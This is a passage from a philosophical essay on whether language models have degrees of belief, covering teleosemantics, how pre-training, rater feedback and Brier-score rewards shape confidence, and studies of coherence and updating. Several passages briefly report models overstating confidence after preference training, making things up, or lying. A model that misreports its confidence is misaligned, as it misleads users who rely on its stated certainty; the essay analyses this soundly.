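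Teleosemanticists disagree about what the frog's signal means. Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, but he noticed that certain ocean bacteria pose a difficulty for this view. They contain tiny magnets that pull them downwards, away from harmful oxygen. Someone who holds a bar magnet above them can draw them up into water where the oxygen kills them. The bacteria's magnets have then misrepresented the situation if their function is to indicate water without oxygen, but have represented it correctly if their function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field.

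Dretske suggested that a creature's states are definitely about something only if the creature can learn new ways of detecting it. A chatbot that recognises true answers only by their familiar wording would not meet this condition, just as the bacteria do not. The case that its state was about a film's director would be stronger if it could also learn from the film's credits, a poster and an interview with the actors. Other philosophers doubt that this solves the problem, because a state with several sources could still be about "one or another of these signs".

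Karen Neander thought the frog's signal is about small, dark, moving things, because the frog's visual system evolved to respond to them. The signal is then true of the pellet, even though the pellet isn't food. She objected that Millikan's theory makes the content too specific. An infected fly would not have fed an ancestral frog well, so on that theory the signal ought to mean "food that is not infected". Millikan replied that frogs can't detect infection, so their visual systems can't have the function of signalling its absence.

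Nicholas Shea asks which outcomes helped a behaviour persist, through evolution, by keeping an individual alive or through learning from feedback. Frogs kept snapping at little black things because they were nutritious, not because they were black, so a frog that catches an inedible pellet has failed. Shea's version of teleosemantics is the easiest to apply to language models because developers train them with feedback.

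The disagreement affects how to classify a chatbot's mistakes. Suppose its confidence state responds to answers that read like an encyclopedia entry, and training kept this state because such answers are usually true. Neander's approach suggests that the state is about the style, so responding to a falsehood written in that style is not an error. For Millikan and Shea, the state is about whatever made responding to the style successful in training, which the chatbot's developers decided.

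### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact copy of him. The copy, called Swampman, would walk to Davidson's house and talk about philosophy. But it has no history, so its states have no functions, and on most versions of teleosemantics they aren't about anything. Many philosophers find this absurd and reject the theory because of it.

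Shea accepts that Swampman's thoughts have no settled content at first, but thinks they would acquire it as Swampman learned from his successes and failures. Defenders of teleosemantics can also compare their theory to the discovery that water is H₂O. They are trying to discover what thoughts are, and being able to recognise thoughts doesn't make people experts on that.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply the case to language models. They imagine a network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained model. They conclude that this "Swamp LLM" would represent nothing, although it would give the same answers with the same confidence scores as the trained model. The copies of a model that companies run on thousands of machines differ from the Swamp LLM because their weights came from training, so they share the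 original's history.

No probe or steering experiment could therefore distinguish a trained model from its swamp twin, since their activations would be identical. Someone who thinks a state counts as a belief because of what it does now will see this as a reason to reject teleosemantics. A teleosemanticist will reply that such experiments show what a state does but not what counts as doing it wrongly, which only the state's history can show.

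Some philosophers base content on functions but define those functions without reference to history. Timothy Schroeder derives a state's function from the systems that currently regulate it, and Bence Nanay from what would currently help the organism survive and reproduce. This approach is appealing for language models because engineers usually want to know what a component does now, regardless of why training preserved it. But Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that these theories face a dilemma. If content depends on an animal's actual condition and surroundings, its states stop being about anything when conditions are bad enough. If content depends on how the animal would behave in standard conditions, something has to determine which conditions are standard, and the most plausible candidate is past selection. Users ask chatbots for facts, short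 stories and deliberate lies, and people would probably decide which use is standard by looking at what developers trained the chatbot for.

### Predicting the next word

During pre-training, the network gets feedback only on the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss for each token is $-\log q$, where $q$ is that probability. Suppose the next word in passages of a certain kind is "Fincher" 90% of the time. The network's average loss on that word is lowest if it gives "Fincher" a probability of 0.9. This would still be true if most of those passages named the wrong director. Pre-training therefore selects token probabilities for matching the frequencies of words. It doesn't directly select anything for matching the chance that the model's own answers are right, because at this stage the model gives no answers of its own.

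Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses an imaginary case to show that whether a model succeeds depends on what its task is. Poland's government moves the capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but for a while hardly anyone hears about it. People keep writing that the capital is Warsaw, and so does a model trained before the move. The model now fails if its task is to name the capital, but still succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Williams thinks that pre-training alone gives a model the second task, because it does not penalize continuations that are likely but false.

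Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's immediate function, predicting tokens, from further functions it may serve by predicting them. On their account, a state is about the world only if it carries information about some part of the world and training selected it for carrying that information.

Proponents of teleosemantic content in language models think it is easy to show that a model's states carry information about the world. A model gets this information only through people's writing, but most people have also only heard or read about enriched uranium, and their thoughts are still about uranium. It is harder to show that training selected the states for carrying this information. Proponents argue that storing a fact once takes less space than memorising the countless sentences that express it, so training should favour states that track the facts behind the text.

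Coelho Mollo and Millière's main evidence is Othello-GPT, whose predicted moves changed when researchers altered its internal record of the board. Training presumably kept this record because tracking the board helped the model predict moves. But Othello has fixed rules and a small board, and a list of legal moves can't misdescribe the game the way people misdescribe the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore claim only that pre-training may sometimes produce internal states that are about the world, in limited areas.

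A 2026 paper, *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, concludes that the states of pretrained models represent how often words occur together rather than the world. On this view, the account that Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on counts against their position, because it requires a history of selection, the condition that current models have most trouble meeting.

Both sides can agree about what information a pretrained model contains, because they disagree only about why training kept it. When most writers get something wrong, predicting the common error gives a lower loss, so a state that tracked only the truth would be at a disadvantage. But a network could still use the truth to work out which words come next. In Williams's example, a model continuing a text by someone who is bad at geography might start from the real capital and then move its answer away from it. Similarly, a graded state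 that tracked how well an article's evidence supports a claim could help predict whether the author will write "probably" or "certainly".

This is a respectable argument that a pretrained network has credence-like states, but those states would be about the claim in the article and wouldn't measure the network's own reliability. The token probability of "Fincher" would still have the function of matching word frequencies, even if the network computed it from a state about the director.

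### What the raters reward

Developers usually then train a chatbot on responses that people have ranked. They either train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices and use its scores as feedback, or adjust the chatbot directly so that preferred responses become more likely.

Coelho Mollo and Millière consider this their strongest case. In their simplest example, judges rank responses only by how accurate they are. Training then strengthens states that help the model give accurate answers. An answer's accuracy depends on the world as well as the words, so these states acquire the function of tracking the world. A model trained this way can still make things up. Its states would then be failing at what training selected them for, as the frog's do when it snaps at a pellet.

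Grindrod objects that preference training is a relatively minor adjustment to a network that could already write impressively, and that it would be odd if this gave the network content it had lacked. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that they aren't trying to explain why the models are impressive. Simple animals have states with content, and a complicated system could produce impressive results without any. Even a small amount of training can change what counts as success. This seems right, but it leaves open which states the training affected. A state that preference training neither changed nor helped to preserve would keep whatever function it had before.

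*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* makes a different objection, that fine-tuning redirects a model's states towards human beliefs. If Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, a rater who hadn't heard about it would still prefer the answer "Warsaw", because she rewards the answer she thinks is true. Her beliefs are true in most of her ratings, so a state that tracked either the truth or her beliefs would do well, but when the two differ, the feedback follows her beliefs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, similarly argues that a model's history of selection connects to the world through the raters. He adds that teleosemantics earned its reputation with animals, which evolution selected for things like feeding and fleeing, and that it explains much less about systems that people select for using language well.

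Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that something always comes between a state and its subject. Light bounces off the fly and forms an image on the frog's retina before the frog reacts, yet few people would say that the frog's signal is about its retina. Raters mostly believe that Warsaw is the capital because it is. Perhaps their beliefs only link that fact to the model's state, as the retinal image links the fly to the frog's signal.

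Millikan's way of ruling out the retina, however, doesn't rule out the raters. She can say that the frog's signal is about food because retinal images and reflected light have never fed a frog. But a rater's approval does determine which of a chatbot's weights are kept, even when the approved answer is false. Paul Pietroski imagined a case with the same structure. His creatures, the kimu, were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a state that occurs when they see something red. They enjoy this state and climb a hill each morning to look at red flowers or the rising sun. The climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. Pietroski thought it obvious that the state is about red. On Millikan's theory it is about the absence of snorf, because that is why the climb helped the kimu survive. If she is right,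 then a chatbot state that responds to true answers, and that training kept only because raters approved of them, is about what raters approve of.

The details of the rating process therefore matter. If raters rely on memory, the 2026 paper's case is stronger. If they look up each answer in a reliable source, errors in their own beliefs no longer affect the feedback much, and it becomes more natural to say that training selected for truth.

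Ratings also depend on how an answer sounds. Raters may prefer confident answers, and there is some evidence that post-training inflates stated confidence. A state that determines how firmly a chatbot speaks could then have the function of matching the firmness that raters like. Its strength would be a poor guide to how likely the answer was to be right, even if the chatbot's states about film directors were accurate.

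### Rewarding calibrated confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and becomes more likely to give the kinds that received a high reward. Developers can make the reward depend on the model's stated confidence as well as its answer. One way is to subtract the Brier score from the reward. This score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

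Suppose that answers of a certain kind are right 60% of the time. If the model states a confidence of 0.6, it loses 0.4², or 0.16, when it is right and 0.6², or 0.36, when it is wrong. On average, it loses 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, which is 0.24. If it states 1.0 instead, it loses nothing when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.40. More generally, if the chance of being right is $p$ and the stated confidence is $q$, the average cost is

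$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

Only $(q-p)^2$ depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when $q$ equals $p$. The model's expected loss is therefore lowest when it states the true chance, and any exaggeration adds its square to that loss. In the example, claiming certainty overstates the chance by 0.4 and adds 0.16 to the expected loss.

This makes the Brier score strictly proper, and Herrmann and Levinstein's dollar payments used the same rule as a reward instead of a penalty. Some rules that look just as sensible aren't proper. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and result, instead of its square. For an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right, stating 0.6 would then bring an average penalty of 0.48, and stating 1.0 only 0.40. Training on that rule would train the model to output full confidence whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong.

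The Brier score also rewards telling easy questions from hard ones. Suppose that half of the questions the model gets right 60% of the time are about film, where it is right 90% of the time, and half are about geography, where it is right 30% of the time. If it states 0.6 for all of them, it loses 0.24 on average. If it states 0.9 for film and 0.3 for geography, it loses 0.09 on film questions and 0.21 on geography questions, for an average of 0.15. So this training favours a state that uses whatever the network can detect about its chance of being right on a particular question.

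If the Brier score were used alone, though, a model could avoid any loss by naming Donald Duck as the director of *Fight Club* with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevented this by giving one point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier score. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, a model that states $p$ as its confidence scores $p-p(1-p)=p^2$ on average. An answer with a 60% chance scores 0.36 and one with a 30% chance scores 0.09, so a model gets the highest average score by giving the likeliest answer and stating its true chance.

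Not all other proper scoring rules combine so well with a point for a correct answer. Under a logarithmic penalty, a model that gives an answer with a 50% chance of being right, and reports 50% confidence, scores an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. An obviously wrong answer such as "Donald Duck", given with 0% confidence, scores zero, so the model would do better to give up on the question.

Damani and colleagues compared their reward with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different articles, the average calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with the Brier term. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63% and 62%. A model that is right 63% of the time and always claims to be certain has a calibration error of 0.37, so ordinary training seems to have left the model claiming near-certainty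 about almost everything. On mathematics problems, the Brier term reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10. It also improved calibration on kinds of questions that weren't in the training.

#### A function or only a correlation?

Teleosemantics gives a reason to treat a confidence score from this training differently from one that just happens to be calibrated. The reward depends on how close the stated confidence is to the chance of being right. If a state helps to produce the stated figure, and training strengthened it because it made the figure more accurate, then the state has the function of tracking that chance. A state that varied with the chance but never affected the figure would not have this function, just as making noise is not a function of the heart. Temperature scaling also gives a network's states no new function, because it only rescales the scores after the network is trained.

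But the experiment doesn't show which of these happened inside the model. Pre-training may already have produced a state that varies with the model's chance of being right, and the new reward may only have connected that state to the figure. The figure would then have acquired a function, but it would be less clear whether the state had acquired one too.

Biologists face a similar question about penguins, whose flippers descend from limbs that evolved for flight. Many philosophers say recent selection determines a trait's function, so a flipper is for swimming. They also count selection that only maintains a trait by weeding out harmful mutations. By that standard, an old state gets a new function if training would have repaired it had it stopped tracking the model's chance of being right. A researcher could test this by damaging the state partway through training. If further training under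 the same reward restored it, but training without the Brier term didn't, that would be good evidence that the reward was maintaining it.

Even with such evidence, the state would not necessarily be a credence about Fincher. The reward depends on whether the model's answer is right, so a state selected by it could be like the teacher's estimate of a pupil's chance of being right rather than a view about the director. The model's answers are also checked against a list that people wrote, which may contain errors. When the list is wrong, the reward favours confidence in the wrong answer, as a mistaken rater does.

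Having a function is also not enough to make a state a belief. An engineer who trains a small program to predict a chatbot's mistakes gives the program's output the function of tracking those mistakes, but nobody would say the program believes anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that models' states can be about the world, but they don't claim that the models believe or understand anything.

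### Content from a matching structure

Some philosophers think a set of states can represent something by sharing its structure, as a map does. Rats have brain cells that each respond to a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the connections between the cells match the layout of the rat's surroundings. Williams examines whether such a match could give a language model's states content, even though the model processes only text.

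A structural match isn't enough for representation, because structures often match by accident. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog would not be representing the asteroids. Landau and Keren describe a related problem in comparisons between language models. Work from 2026 showed that bigger models offer more opportunities for chance similarities, and many reported similarities disappeared once this was taken into account.

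Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the match. Its processing must be sensitive to the relations between its states, and its success must depend on how well those relations match those in the world. There is some evidence of such sensitivity. Merullo and colleagues found that certain models answer questions about capitals partly by adding a list of numbers to the activations for a country. The list that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" also tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", but in 37% of cases adding the list made no difference.

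It is harder to show that success depends on a match with the world. A model's states for capitals could match the real relation between countries and their capitals, or the way people pair the names in writing. These two patterns are nearly the same, but "Australia" may well appear with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". Williams suggests adjusting a model's activations towards one pattern and then the other, to see which improves its performance more. Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. They pushed activations away from the correct positions of cities, and the models became worse at naming a city's country. But they didn't test the pattern of word use for comparison.

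A researcher could run the same experiment on a model's confidence states, ordered from weakest to strongest. This order might match how likely the model's answers are to be right, or how often people have written those answers. The researcher could adjust the order to match first one and then the other more closely, and check which change helped more.

What counts as helping depends on the model's task, so training history matters here too. For a model with only pre-training, Williams would measure whether the change gave more probability to the words people write. For one trained on ratings of accuracy, he would measure whether the model gave more true answers. He thinks Chen and colleagues used the wrong measure, since they judged models with only pre-training by whether their geography was correct. So structural correspondence is only a partial alternative to teleosemantics. It offers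 a different account of which states could be about Poland, but Williams still uses training to decide what counts as getting Poland right.

### When an overconfident answer is an error

Suppose Poland has moved its capital to Kraków and a chatbot still answers "Warsaw, 95%". The answer is false, but whether the confidence state behind it has failed to perform its own function depends on what training selected that state to do.

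If the 95% comes from a state that pre-training selected for matching people's writing, and 95% of writers still put "Warsaw", the state has succeeded. A user who takes the figure for a credence about Poland has misread it, because it is about what people write. If raters' approval shaped the state, whether it has succeeded depends on the dispute about the raters' beliefs. On the view in *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, the state has succeeded if raters would still agree with it. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, it has failed if the raters were asked to reward accuracy.

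Under the Brier reward, one wrong answer doesn't prove a failure, since answers with a 95% chance of being right should be wrong one time in twenty. But if the chatbot said 95% for a large group of answers and only 60% of them were right, it would lose an extra 0.35², or about 0.12, per answer, and training would have selected against the state responsible. That state would be misrepresenting the chance of being right in the fullest sense the theory allows. Like the frog's eyes, it might still be working perfectly, but the move to Kraków would have put it in conditions that differ from those in which training selected it.

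A chatbot may have gone through all of these kinds of training in turn, and some of its states may have served each of them. In a later discussion of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that such an unusual history gives models' states contents that don't correspond to any human concept. A confidence state might track some mixture of what people write, what raters like and what answer keys accept, and "95%" would then be a rough translation of it. Someone with only the finished weights could measure how well the state correlated with each of these, but on this theory she would need the training record to know what the state represents, and therefore when it is wrong.

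## Whether the numbers measure a single degree of belief

Even if a model has a state about David Fincher that varies in strength, a researcher measuring that strength has to choose among the usual measures, which give different results. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave school maths problems to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. On average, the model reported 92% confidence in its answers, its most frequent answer to a problem made up 51% of its samples, and the token probability of its answers was 35%. It got between 24% and 30% of the problems right, depending on which score the researchers were collecting.

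If GPT-4o had a credence in its answers, these scores couldn't all be equal to it. They might still measure one credence on different scales, as Fahrenheit and Celsius thermometers measure temperature. But then they should rise and fall together, and on a set of science questions they didn't. When Kim and colleagues showed GPT-4o passages that reached the right answer by a guess or a vague memory, token probability rose from 62% to 83% and sampling agreement from 87% to 96%, while reported confidence fell from 92.5% to 90%. These are averages over 200 questions, and the last change is small, so all three scores could still depend on a single credence, but anyone who thinks so has to explain how each score is related to it.

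### What researchers mean by a model's confidence

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who say how confident a model is mean it literally, but that the evidence that models have degrees of belief is inconclusive. They also argue that even if models have them, the usual methods may not track them, in which case most of what researchers say about particular models' degrees of belief is false.

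To support the literal reading, they point out that researchers make statements that seem to describe a model's state and back them with measurements, as if the statements could be right or wrong. They then reject two ways of reading the statements as shorthand.

"The model is 75% confident" can mean only that the network gives some token a probability of 0.75. But researchers also describe models as confident about claims that aren't about tokens, such as that Fincher directed *Fight Club* or that an argument is valid.

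On the other reading, the 75% is a useful figure that researchers can extract without claiming that it reflects a state of confidence. That is enough for an engineer who wants to warn users about doubtful answers. Keeling and Street reply that many researchers say they want honest models. Kadavath and colleagues hoped for systems that evaluate their own confidence faithfully. Amanda Askell and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it is not enough for a model to imitate what a humble expert would say. These aims make sense only if a model could have one level of confidence and report another.

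That seems right about researchers who have this aim. An engineer who builds a filter for doubtful answers may not be speaking literally, and Keeling and Street allow for exceptions. A claim meant literally can also be false. If models have no credences, every statement about how high a model's credence is will be false, however careful the measurement.

Keeling and Street approach the question of whether models have credences by asking what credences would explain. A model given commands such as "move left" can find its way around a simulated environment and then describe the layout. It may do this by becoming more or less confident about what is where, but it may instead use statistical patterns in text. Credences are therefore a possible explanation of the ability, but not clearly the best one.

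### Chance and the user's settings

Any single confidence figure a model reports depends partly on chance. A researcher can ask the same question 100 times and see where the figures cluster, but the user's settings affect that distribution, just as they affect how often sampled answers agree. Keeling and Street therefore prefer the training temperature, normally 1, with no restriction on sampling.

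There is a good argument for reading a network's probabilities at the temperature used in training. If the developers had trained the network at a temperature of 2 instead of 1, it would have needed logits twice as large to fit the same text, and dividing those by 2 would have produced the same probabilities. So the weights are fitted to the training temperature, and a user who changes only the temperature is misreading them.

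The argument is weaker for a chatbot that has been through reinforcement learning. Suppose that, on questions of a certain kind, the model's first candidate answer has a 60% chance of being right and its second has a 40% chance, and that training gives one point for each right answer. A model that always gives the first candidate averages 0.6 points. A model that gives the first 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time averages 0.52 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Training therefore favours giving the same answer every time. Sampling agreement would move towards 100%, even at temperature 1 with no restrictions, while the chance of being right stayed at 60%.

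A person would behave the same way. Someone who is 60% sure that Fincher directed the film will probably say "Fincher" every time if a quizmaster asks her 100 times. So even with the natural settings, Keeling and Street are still right that nobody has described a mechanism that would make the frequency of an answer match the model's credence in it.

### From tokens to claims

A researcher can read token probabilities directly, so the measurement doesn't depend on chance. But these are probabilities of tokens, whereas a credence is a degree of belief in a claim, so she needs a principle that links the two.

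Suppose someone asks a language model "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and the model's probabilities for the next token are 0.55 for "Yes", 0.15 for "yes", 0.10 for "No", 0.12 for "probably" and 0.08 for everything else. Keeling and Street consider three rules for deriving a credence from these probabilities, and each rule gives a different one.

| Rule | What it counts | Calculation | Credence |
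|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | the token "Yes" | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Additive | every token that means yes | 0.55 + 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Normalised | yes as a share of yes and no | 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.10) | 0.875 |

The simple rule fails because it counts only "Yes", although "yes" and "sure" give the same answer. If probability shifted from "Yes" to either of these, the rule would assign the model a lower credence, even though the model would agree just as often.

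The additive rule fixes this but counts irrelevant tokens against the claim. Networks give some probability to words like "Basingstoke", which neither affirm nor deny anything about Fincher. If the share of such tokens rose from the example's 0.08 to 0.30, and all other tokens shrank proportionally, the additive rule would lower the credence from 0.70 to 0.53, even though the change would be no reason to doubt that Fincher directed the film.

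The normalised rule leaves out "probably" along with the irrelevant tokens. Keeling and Street object that "probably" expresses an attitude to the claim as much as "Yes" does. The objection looks minor here, because "probably" has only 0.12. But suppose another network gives 0.14 to "Yes" and "yes" together, 0.02 to "No", 0.76 to "probably" and 0.08 to the rest. The normalised rule again gives 0.14/0.16, or 0.875, though this network would usually answer "probably".

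A more complex rule could include the hedged answers, but it would have to combine how probable a word is with how much confidence the word expresses. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to do this. If "probably" counts as a full yes, the second network's credence is 0.90/0.92, or 0.98. If "Yes" stands for certainty and "probably" for 70%, the credence is (0.14 + 0.7 × 0.76)/0.92, or 0.73. The same two methods give the first network 0.89 and 0.85. The choice of method therefore matters much more when a model hedges often.

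Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend a version of the normalised rule that deliberately excludes hedged answers. They argue that a speaker should say "I'm certain" only if her credence is high. To check whether a model's hedges are appropriate, a researcher must compare them with its credence, and the check would be circular if the hedges had helped to determine that credence. As a practical short cut, they suggest counting only "Yes" and "No", which in the first example gives 0.55/0.65, or about 0.85, instead of 0.875.

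This is a good reason to keep hedges out of the definition, but it doesn't show that what remains is a credence. For the second network, the rule would base the model's credence on 16% of its probability. Hofweber and colleagues find it natural that a stronger belief makes "yes" more likely, other things being equal. That may be so, but someone 70% sure and someone 95% sure might both say "yes" every time. The rule would also give the wrong credence for a model that lies. Hofweber and colleagues accept this, since they mean the rule to capture only the beliefs that a model reveals in its answers.

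The result of the normalised rule depends on the temperature too. For the first network, it is 0.78 at temperature 2 and 0.97 at temperature 0.5, so anyone who uses the rule must also justify their choice of temperature.

### Asking the same thing in other words

Each of these rules starts from one wording of the question, and rewording it can change the result. Suppose the normalised rule gave 0.875 for "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and 0.70 for "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" Keeling and Street point out that it would be arbitrary to choose one wording over the other.

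A researcher could average the results over many wordings. Keeling and Street mention a similar method but say it would need its own justification. The average depends on which wordings the researcher includes. Using one wording of each kind gives 0.79, while using one of the first kind and nine like the second gives 0.72, and either figure may not correspond to anything in the model.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses superficial differences in wording to test whether a model's probabilities attach to events or only to descriptions of them. The test treats each probability as a price. If the model's probabilities price a ticket that pays £1 at 70p under one description of an event and 87.5p under another, a trader can buy the ticket from the model at the lower price and sell it back at the higher one. The trader makes 17.5p whether or not the ticket pays out.

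### Bets that lose for certain

Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. Each bet looks fair to the person who accepts it, but together the bets guarantee that person a loss. The argument assumes that someone with a credence of 0.8 in a claim would be willing either to buy or to sell a ticket for 80p if the ticket pays £1 when the claim is true.

Suppose a model gives 0.8 to the claim that Fincher directed *Fight Club* and 0.4 to the claim that he didn't. A trader sells it a ticket on each claim, for 80p and 40p, and each ticket pays £1 if its claim is true. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the model spends £1.20, gets back £1 and loses 20p. If its scores were 0.5 and 0.4, the trader would buy both tickets from it for 90p and collect £1, and the model would lose 10p.

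The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of betting prices avoids a sure loss if and only if a single probability function fits all of them. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) uses this theorem to test language models. A researcher collects a model's probabilities for a group of related events, treats them as betting prices, and has a computer search for a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. If there isn't one, the probabilities are coherent. The researcher doesn't need to know which events happened, so she can test forecasts about next year as easily as facts about old films.

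Some Dutch books exploit a claim and its denial, while others exploit the fact that one event includes another. For example, Fincher can't be more likely to have directed both *Fight Club* and *Seven* than to have directed *Fight Club*. *From Prompts to Posteriors* treats the existence of a Dutch book as yes or no, because doubling the bets doubles the loss. To measure how incoherent a model is, a researcher has to limit the size of the bets and can then use the largest guaranteed profit as the measure, much as *Revealed Rationality* uses the best Dutch book as a penalty.

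*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures the incoherence of models' forecasts as the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against them. The forecasts concerned events that Andrews and Sarkar generated from stock market data. The incoherence was substantial, and it was greater when the events had more logical connections with one another. Irrelevant details in the context could make it about ten times greater.

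The finding about irrelevant details is stronger evidence against a single credence than the finding about connected events. A person whose estimates were each slightly off would also be easier to exploit on a group of closely connected events, because the errors could conflict in more ways. But an irrelevant detail gives no reason to change one's credence in an event, so a forecast that shifts with such details depends on something other than a stable view of the event.

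#### One believer or several?

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) allows two explanations for a model's incoherent reports. The beliefs behind the reports may break the axioms of probability, or the method of measurement may fail to capture those beliefs accurately. The paper considers two-step questions, such as where the director of *Fight Club* was born. If a model is 80% sure who directed the film, and 90% sure of his birthplace assuming it has the right director, it should be 72% sure of both steps. It should never be more confident in both steps than in the first alone.

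According to the paper, asking these questions in separate conversations makes no difference, since a trader can place each bet in a different conversation and still win. That is true if the conversations share a single believer. But suppose each conversation has its own believer, which is one answer to the question of whose credence a score expresses. Then 0.8 for a claim in one conversation and 0.4 for its denial in another may just be a disagreement, with one believer 80% sure of Fincher and the other 60% sure. A trader can profit from two people who disagree even if both are coherent.

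Asking both questions in one conversation would settle that, but it would also make the test easier to pass, because a model that has just written "80%" can subtract from 100 to get the second figure, whether or not it has any credence. A researcher could instead copy the conversation, ask one question in each copy and compare the answers. The copies would share everything up to the last question, including any view the model had formed by then.

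### Changing credence with new evidence

A coherent believer at one moment might still respond badly to evidence. The standard rule is that, after learning something, a person's new credence in a claim should equal her old credence in the claim given what she has learned. Suppose she is 80% sure that Fincher directed the film. Then she sees a poster that credits Sofia Coppola. She thinks there was a 5% chance of seeing such a poster if Fincher was the director and a 60% chance if he wasn't. Her new credence in Fincher should be

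$$\frac{0.8\times 0.05}{0.8\times 0.05+0.2\times 0.6}=0.25$$

In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) studied coherence and updating in small networks trained from scratch. They invented a language in which every sentence says that one of 200 objects comes before or after another. Each network was trained on 100,000 texts by fifteen simulated authors, who were each consistent but didn't all agree with one another. To measure a network's degree of belief that object *a* comes before object *b*, they put a gap between the two names and took the probability the network gave to "before".

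The networks' credences were far from coherent, even though every text was coherent. Swapping the order of two sentences in the context could change a credence. In some networks, more than 15% of the cases tested broke a rule linking "*a* before *b*" and "*b* before *c*" to "*a* before *c*". The networks did pass the test that credences in a claim and its denial should add up to 1, but the method nearly guaranteed this. "Before" and "after" fill the same gap, so their probabilities must add up to almost 1 once a network has learned that nothing else fits. The normalised rule guarantees a sum of 1, as with 0.875 and 0.125, if a researcher uses the figure for "No" as the credence in the denial. To test a model's coherence, she has to ask about the denial separately.

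Betz and Richardson then had each network write texts that started from claims it gave high probabilities, and train on those texts. Most measures of coherence improved. Next they introduced a sentence that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. Networks that went on training on their own texts accepted the new sentence and adjusted related credences roughly as the rule for updating requires. Networks that trained on the new sentence alone became badly incoherent. Betz and Richardson conclude that the successful networks are, at most, "noisy Bayesian agents". Their experiment shows that word prediction, with the right further training, can produce a fairly coherent set of numbers, but it doesn't show that chatbots have had such training.

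#### How two chatbots responded

Kim and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on science, trivia and maths questions. They asked each question without evidence, with a passage that supported the right answer, and with altered passages. Some altered passages contained false statements that conflicted with the original, some mixed true and false statements, and some left out half the sentences. Others were taken from a different question or gave bad reasons for the right answer. Kim and colleagues then used all three scores to compare average confidence with and without each kind of passage. These are the results for GPT-4o on the science questions.

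| Passage | Reported confidence | Sampling agreement | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 87.2% | 62.1% |
| Supports the right answer | 98.6% | 96.8% | 79.9% |
| Makes false statements | 87.5% | 87.1% | 65.3% |
| Right answer, bad reasons | 90.2% | 95.9% | 83.3% |
| Belongs to another question | 86.1% | 85.2% | 56.5% |

A supporting passage raised confidence in all 18 combinations of model, subject and score. In a further test with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, it raised confidence in eight of nine combinations, but the model's reported confidence on trivia fell from 91% to 88%. Passages that mixed true and false statements had almost the same effect as purely true ones.

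Irrelevant passages lowered reported confidence in five of six cases, though they should have made no difference, and accuracy fell as well. When Kim and colleagues used passages from a completely different subject, the scores stayed closer to those without evidence. A passage about another scientific topic may have suggested a wrong answer, which a passage about arithmetic would be less likely to do.

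The three scores also responded differently to the quality of the evidence. Reported confidence and sampling agreement were higher after stronger evidence, such as a recent finding rather than an old one, but token probability showed no consistent change. Gemini reported 98% confidence after reading passages from reputable sources and 82% after reading anonymous posts, though it was right about equally often. The token probability of its answers was 94% after the reputable sources and 96% after the posts. If both scores measured a single degree of belief, one of them failed to reflect a large change in it.

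Kim and colleagues found that passages with false statements had no significant effect on confidence, and they took this as a failure to follow the Bayesian rule. But their figures suggest that averaging hid changes in opposite directions. Across the two models and three subjects, five of the six results for reported confidence fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. The sixth, GPT-3.5's confidence on maths problems, rose from 74% to 93%, which brought the average change to almost exactly zero. The model's accuracy on those problems dropped from 8% to 2%.

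GPT-3.5 may have believed the false statements. Kim and colleagues measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave, and evidence can change that answer. Suppose a model answers "Fincher, 80%" and then, after reading a false article, "Coppola, 80%". Its confidence in its answer hasn't changed, but its credence in Fincher has fallen from 0.8 to at most 0.2, which could be what the rule requires. A better test would be to ask the model how likely one particular claim is before and after it reads the article.

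A test that found no effect is also weak evidence that there was none, since each test compared only six pairs of averages. Kim and colleagues didn't give the passages to people, so their study can't show whether the models responded worse than a person would.

### Must a language model be coherent?

People's probability judgments are often incoherent. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about a woman called Linda who had been concerned with social justice as a student. Most thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. We don't conclude that these people had no beliefs about Linda, so incoherence alone can't show that a language model has no credences.

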